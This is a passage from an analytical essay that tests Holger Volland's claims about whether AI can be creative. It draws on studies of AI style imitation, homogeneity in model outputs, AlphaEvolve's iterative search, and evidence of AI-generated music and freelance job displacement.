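The division of labour is easiest to see with the painter Roman Lipski. In the essay for Stiftung Niedersachsen, Volland says that Lipski works with an algorithm he calls "AIR – Artificial Intelligence Roman". The program learned from Lipski's own paintings and produces new images from them. Lipski picks out what interests him in these images and paints the canvas by hand, so the program is more a source of ideas than a rival. Volland again avoids exaggeration and presents this as a case of AI extending what an artist can do.

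He also points to the apps for editing photos, composing music and designing videos that anyone could download from Apple, Google or Microsoft. He writes that they let laypeople get creative results easily, and that apps trained on the work of great artists can make even a banal snapshot feel like art. He names none of them, but Prisma, which was popular in the summer of 2016, fits the description because it redrew photographs to resemble a well-known painting or graphic style.

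The technique behind such apps is called *style transfer*. A neural network that has learned to recognise objects measures what is where in the photograph and what colours and textures the painting has. The software then produces a picture with the layout of the photograph and the colours and textures of the painting. The user takes the photograph, picks the style and decides whether to keep the result, but somebody else invented the style. The software supplies the craftsmanship that Volland's laypeople lack. In his essay, Volland also predicts that programs will take over the design of online banners, but he describes no particular layout tool.

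### Fifty authors and 159 readers

The programs of 2016 are now outdated, and newer experiments set a harder test than whether people can recognize a machine's work. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had writers with postgraduate training in creative writing compete with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to see whose text was better. Both sides wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of fifty award-winning authors, and 159 readers, some of them experts, compared the passages in pairs without knowing where they came from.

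When the models had only instructions and examples, the experts clearly preferred the human writers. The odds ratios for the AI text were 0.16 for faithfulness to the style and 0.13 for quality, where 1 would mean no preference. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors, the experts preferred the AI text, with odds ratios of 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality. Lay readers, whose first judgments had been mixed, also shifted toward the AI text.

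Like The Next Rembrandt, this is an imitation of style, but in prose and with a much stronger result. The imitation now holds up when experts compare it directly with the work of trained people. The styles still came from the fifty authors, and a 450-word passage doesn't show whether a model can sustain a novel. But the Rembrandt project in Amsterdam needed a bank, an advertising agency, two museums and eighteen months to produce one portrait, while training the model on one author and generating the text cost a median of 81 dollars.

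## What does Volland think human artists have that machines lack?

When he looked at the Rembrandt portrait, Volland asked himself whether self-determined, intuitive and creative action was the only advantage people still had over machines, which he thought had more stamina and power in every other discipline. He also asked what power machines would gain over people by taking over creativity. He leaves both questions open in the introduction. In the language chapter he begins to answer when he remarks that readers feel Shakespeare understood them because he was one of them. This answer relies on the life that writer and reader share, an idea Volland developed only in his 2019 essay.

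### A sentence from Hermann Hesse

The book contains a good test case, although Volland uses it for another purpose. As a schoolboy he marked a sentence in Hesse's novel *Siddhartha* in which the hero sees how alone he is and feels his heart freeze like a small animal. He learned from it that language can convey feelings far beyond the meaning of the words. He doesn't mention knowing anything about Hesse's life. If a program had written the same sentence, though, he would have had less reason to believe that its author had ever felt that way.

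In a 2024 paper, *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak separated the effect of a reply's words from the effect of believing a person wrote them. Participants described a difficult situation and received a reply from either a chatbot or a person, and the researchers varied independently whether the label named a chatbot or a person. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from a chatbot. A short sympathetic reply is very different from *Hamlet*, but the result suggests that Volland is half right, because words can make people feel understood without a human author, but believing in one adds to the effect.

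### Process and result

In his essay for Stiftung Niedersachsen, Volland advises separating the creative process from its result when asking whether AI can be creative. He writes that people constantly compare what they are making with their own identity as they work, partly unconsciously. Upbringing, learning and experience form this identity and give each artist particular talents, aims and values. Algorithms have no identity, no experience of their own and no senses, so they cannot make this comparison.

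Hesse shows what Volland means. He stopped writing *Siddhartha* for more than a year because, as he later explained, he could write about the suffering ascetic but not about the man who triumphs and says yes to life. He had not lived that part yet, which would not have stopped a program from writing the second half.

Volland suggests that algorithms may not need what they lack. Many human artists want to fulfil themselves through their work, but AI systems have no such aim. People program them to produce results comparable with those of human models. He cites DeepBach and Elgammal's program as evidence that this works.

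That concession is hard to reconcile with his claim that a work seems to convince other people more when it matches its maker's identity more closely. He offers no evidence for this claim. Elgammal's experiment and the 2025 contest over fifty authors' styles both count against it, because people who did not know who or what had made the works sometimes preferred the machine's. Short blind tests like these show that a work can convince people without a personal identity behind it, but they don't measure what a reader gains from knowing the author.

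Part of Volland's list is also out of date. Leading AI models now take in pictures and sound, so a system can look at an image it has just produced and correct it. Companies also train their chatbots to keep a consistent character, with values the company has chosen, which gives a model something to compare a draft with. But the model did not acquire these values by growing up, and it has no experience of illness, marriage or hardship to draw on.

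### Unusual, individual and intended ideas

Volland expects it to become increasingly hard to tell human and machine-made results apart, but he insists that the machine's results always lack "brilliant", unusual and therefore individual ideas, as well as the personal experience an artist brings to a work. Among machines, he thinks only strong AI, which did not exist when he wrote, could contribute such individual and "above all intended" influences.

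An idea can be unusual without being individual in Volland's sense. Moshkovitz found the code in the Unique Games proof bizarre and alien, but it expressed nobody's personal experience. Chance can also produce something unusual. The claim that machines lack unusual ideas can be tested by examining what they make, and as of late 2026 it is wrong, at least in mathematics. Volland's case is much stronger for ideas that come from a life of one's own.

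Intention is harder to find in a finished work than Volland assumes. Elgammal's viewers rated the program's pictures as more intentionally composed than the paintings by people. Human artists have also sometimes tried to get rid of intention. For *Music of Changes* (1951), the American composer John Cage tossed coins to settle the pitches, durations and loudness of the notes. A listener can't tell from a single note that Cage did not choose it. Volland could fairly reply that Cage intended to use coins and drew up the charts he used them to select from. But then the intention lies in setting up the procedure, and people set up procedures for machines too. Elgammal and his colleagues intended their program to avoid established styles, even though they didn't choose any particular picture.

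So a machine's lack of an identity matters more to who the author is than to how creative the work is. Volland's own definition of creativity doesn't mention identity. A canvas by Lipski has an author with a biography, although some of its ideas came from his software. German copyright law similarly protects only "personal intellectual creations", so a picture made by a machine without enough human shaping has no author in the legal sense, however original it looks.

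He does add a list of abilities that creativity requires:

- awareness of a problem
- a wealth of ideas
- flexible thinking
- improvisation
- fitting a solution to reality
- an idea that nobody could mistake for someone else's

Only the last comes close to requiring an identity, and a recognisable style would satisfy it. The first is more interesting because Hesse had to find his own problem, whereas somebody usually gives a program one.

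Strong AI wouldn't necessarily have what current machines lack, because Volland defines it by breadth alone. A machine could master every intellectual task and still have had no childhood. General-purpose systems already cover far more fields than the programs he wrote about, but this breadth has not given any of them a life to write about. If experience is what matters, Volland should have reserved these ideas for machines that have it, rather than for strong AI.

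### The claim that AI needs no process

In the same essay, Volland describes human creativity as a process that takes time. It begins with the wish to solve a problem. People then reflect, discard intermediate results and arrive at a result they have evaluated, which becomes part of their experience. He says AI, by contrast, needs no process and produces the creative result at once.

This fits one of his examples, Elgammal's generator, which after training turns a set of random numbers into a picture in a single pass. DeepBach, which Volland praises three pages earlier, does revise its harmonies note by note, but it never discards a poor version and starts again, so its revision involves little judgement.

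More recent systems do judge and discard. Since late 2024, companies have trained language models to write out long working notes before they answer, in which a model can plan, notice a mistake and try another approach. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which the company presented in May 2025, builds the cycle into its design:

1. A language model proposes changes to a piece of computer code.
2. An automatic test runs each new version and scores it.
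3. The system stores promising versions and discards weak ones.
4. The model uses the stored versions as material for its next proposals.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs, and it would be odd to say that no process led to this result.

Volland is still partly right. People chose the problem and wrote the test, and a novel has no test as clear as counting multiplications. A model that judges its own story relies on standards it learned from human texts and human ratings. The last stage in his account also differs for machines. Finishing a book changes a novelist as a writer, but finishing a story doesn't by itself change a model with fixed weights, though the model can save notes for the next story and its makers can train it further.

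His claim is strongest when applied to the user. Someone who orders a poem receives it within seconds and goes through none of the stages. Volland says that people practise creative abilities from kindergarten onwards so that they can solve larger problems later. If they often skip this practice, they lose its benefit, however many drafts the machine discarded.

### From "quite creative" to the light bulb

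Volland returned to the subject in episode 32 of the m.next podcast, "Noch ist der Mensch kreativer als KI" ("Humans are still more creative than AI"). The agency behind the podcast, marbet, gives no date for the conversation. It covers ChatGPT, so it took place after November 2022, and the written summary went online in September 2024. The conversation may be older than its summary, because m.next's *Ist Künstliche Intelligenz nur ein Marketing-Gag?* (2024), the summary of episode 2, went online in the same month.

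The title seems more skeptical than Volland was in 2018, when he called the Rembrandt program "quite creative", but the two views are compatible because a program can be quite creative and less creative than people. The word "still" in the title also leaves room for that to change. According to marbet's summary, which is sharper than Volland's quoted words, machines have so far only imitated human creativity and lack the human drive to be original and unique. They learn how to improve things, the summary adds, while people also have drives such as pleasure in destruction.

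The summary doesn't explain that last example, but art has plenty of cases. In 1953 Robert Rauschenberg asked Willem de Kooning for a drawing, spent weeks erasing it and exhibited the nearly blank sheet. A program can erase a drawing if someone tells it to. Elgammal's program was even designed to move away from existing styles, so a machine can pursue originality as a goal. But as far as anyone knows, the program takes no pleasure in this, and it never cared about the styles it moved away from.

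marbet quotes Volland as saying that when people and machines work together, the best of both worlds "naturally" comes together and the output is certainly creative. This is a safer claim than the one he made in 2018. A painter and a brush also produce creative work together, but that doesn't make the brush creative, so we can only judge the machine by what it contributed. Lipski's assistant contributes more than a brush because it gives him ideas.

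Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did relatively better at creating something than at making a decision, but few of the experiments tested creative tasks.

Volland's wording has changed more clearly than his verdict on creativity. In 2018 he chose to write about programs as persons, but on the podcast he calls them "data-processing systems" and says he does so quite deliberately. He compares ChatGPT to the light bulb, which let people use electricity for night work, evening city life and safer streets. He doesn't believe machines will completely take over people's work, and he hopes they will help people interpret data and do their jobs better, above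 all in medicine.

There is no known public statement by Volland from 2025 or 2026 on whether machines are creative. Rowohlt's description of his 2024 book, *OVERLOAD*, does not address the question.

### One river and 1,250 metaphors

Volland's 2019 essay predicts three effects on culture, whether or not the machines deserve to be called creative. First, tools that help people create will establish very high and very uniform standards of taste. His example is Instagram portraits, in which faces had already come to look alike. Phone makers then built this standard into their cameras, with software that detects smiles, strengthens colours and makes faces look younger.

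*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, provides strong evidence of uniformity in text. The researchers gave a large number of language models open-ended requests, which have many good answers. In one test, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, with settings that allow considerable randomness. The 1,250 answers fell into two main groups, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. Different companies built many of these models, so a user who switches from one to another for a fresh idea may well get the same metaphor.

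The experiment measured what machines write, whereas Volland worried about what people come to like. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser came closer to his concern in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They gave some writers story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the resulting stories as better on average, but the stories resembled one another more than those of writers who had worked alone. This loss of variety is very close to what Volland feared.

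Uniformity is avoidable, however. In the same contest over fifty authors' styles, ChatGPT conspicuously overused clichés with ordinary prompting, which is how most people use it. Training it on one author's works largely removed this tendency.

Volland's second prediction is that people will have to compete with machines and be measured against their perfection, which will often leave people feeling inadequate. He gives no evidence for this, and his own argument is somewhat reassuring. If machine work is polished but lacks individual ideas, polish will become common and individual ideas will stand out more. Chess players have been compared with machines for decades, and people still watch grandmasters even though anyone with a phone can now see immediately when one blunders.

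### Music for shops

Volland calls the third effect *serial creation*. Factories could already make many copies of one work, but a trained system can make endless different works. He expected companies to choose AI over human composers for advertisements and background music in shops because it would cost less. He also expected social media to fill with posts designed by software.

Machines now generate music in large quantities, but finding listeners for it has proved much harder. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer reported that it was receiving about 50,000 entirely AI-generated tracks a day, roughly a third of all new music delivered to it. These tracks made up only about half a per cent of what people played. Rowohlt's text for *OVERLOAD* had forecast that well over 90 per cent of content would be synthetic by 2026. The share of new music at Deezer was still far below that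 a few weeks before the year began.

But Volland expected composers to lose commissions for background music and advertising, which don't need devoted listeners. *Jobkiller KI*, a 2026 article by Schulz and Zimmermann in the newspaper of the German Cultural Council, describes the same thing happening on a small scale. Instead of going to a designer, a couple who want a wedding invitation type a few details into one program, get a poem from ChatGPT and have an image generator add the pictures. The article compares the upheaval to the arrival of robots in factories, and cites plans by the broadcaster RTL to cut 600 jobs while it looks for savings from AI in its news production. It also maintains that culture will not run out of work because artists carry on however poor their prospects, which may be true, but artists without commissions still need an income.

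In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu analysed almost 1.4 million job advertisements posted on a large international platform for freelancers from July 2021 to July 2023. Because demand for freelancers was changing anyway, they compared types of work that AI could easily take over with types that depended more on manual effort, before and after ChatGPT and image generators appeared. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and programming had fallen by 21 per cent relative to the comparison group. After image generators appeared, those for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17 per cent.

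These jobs are the kind of paid work Volland had in mind, and the drop came quickly. The study can't confirm his prediction about composers, because audio work was part of its comparison group. Freelancers also didn't all lose in the same way. The remaining writing and programming jobs were more complex and better paid, but more people competed for each one.
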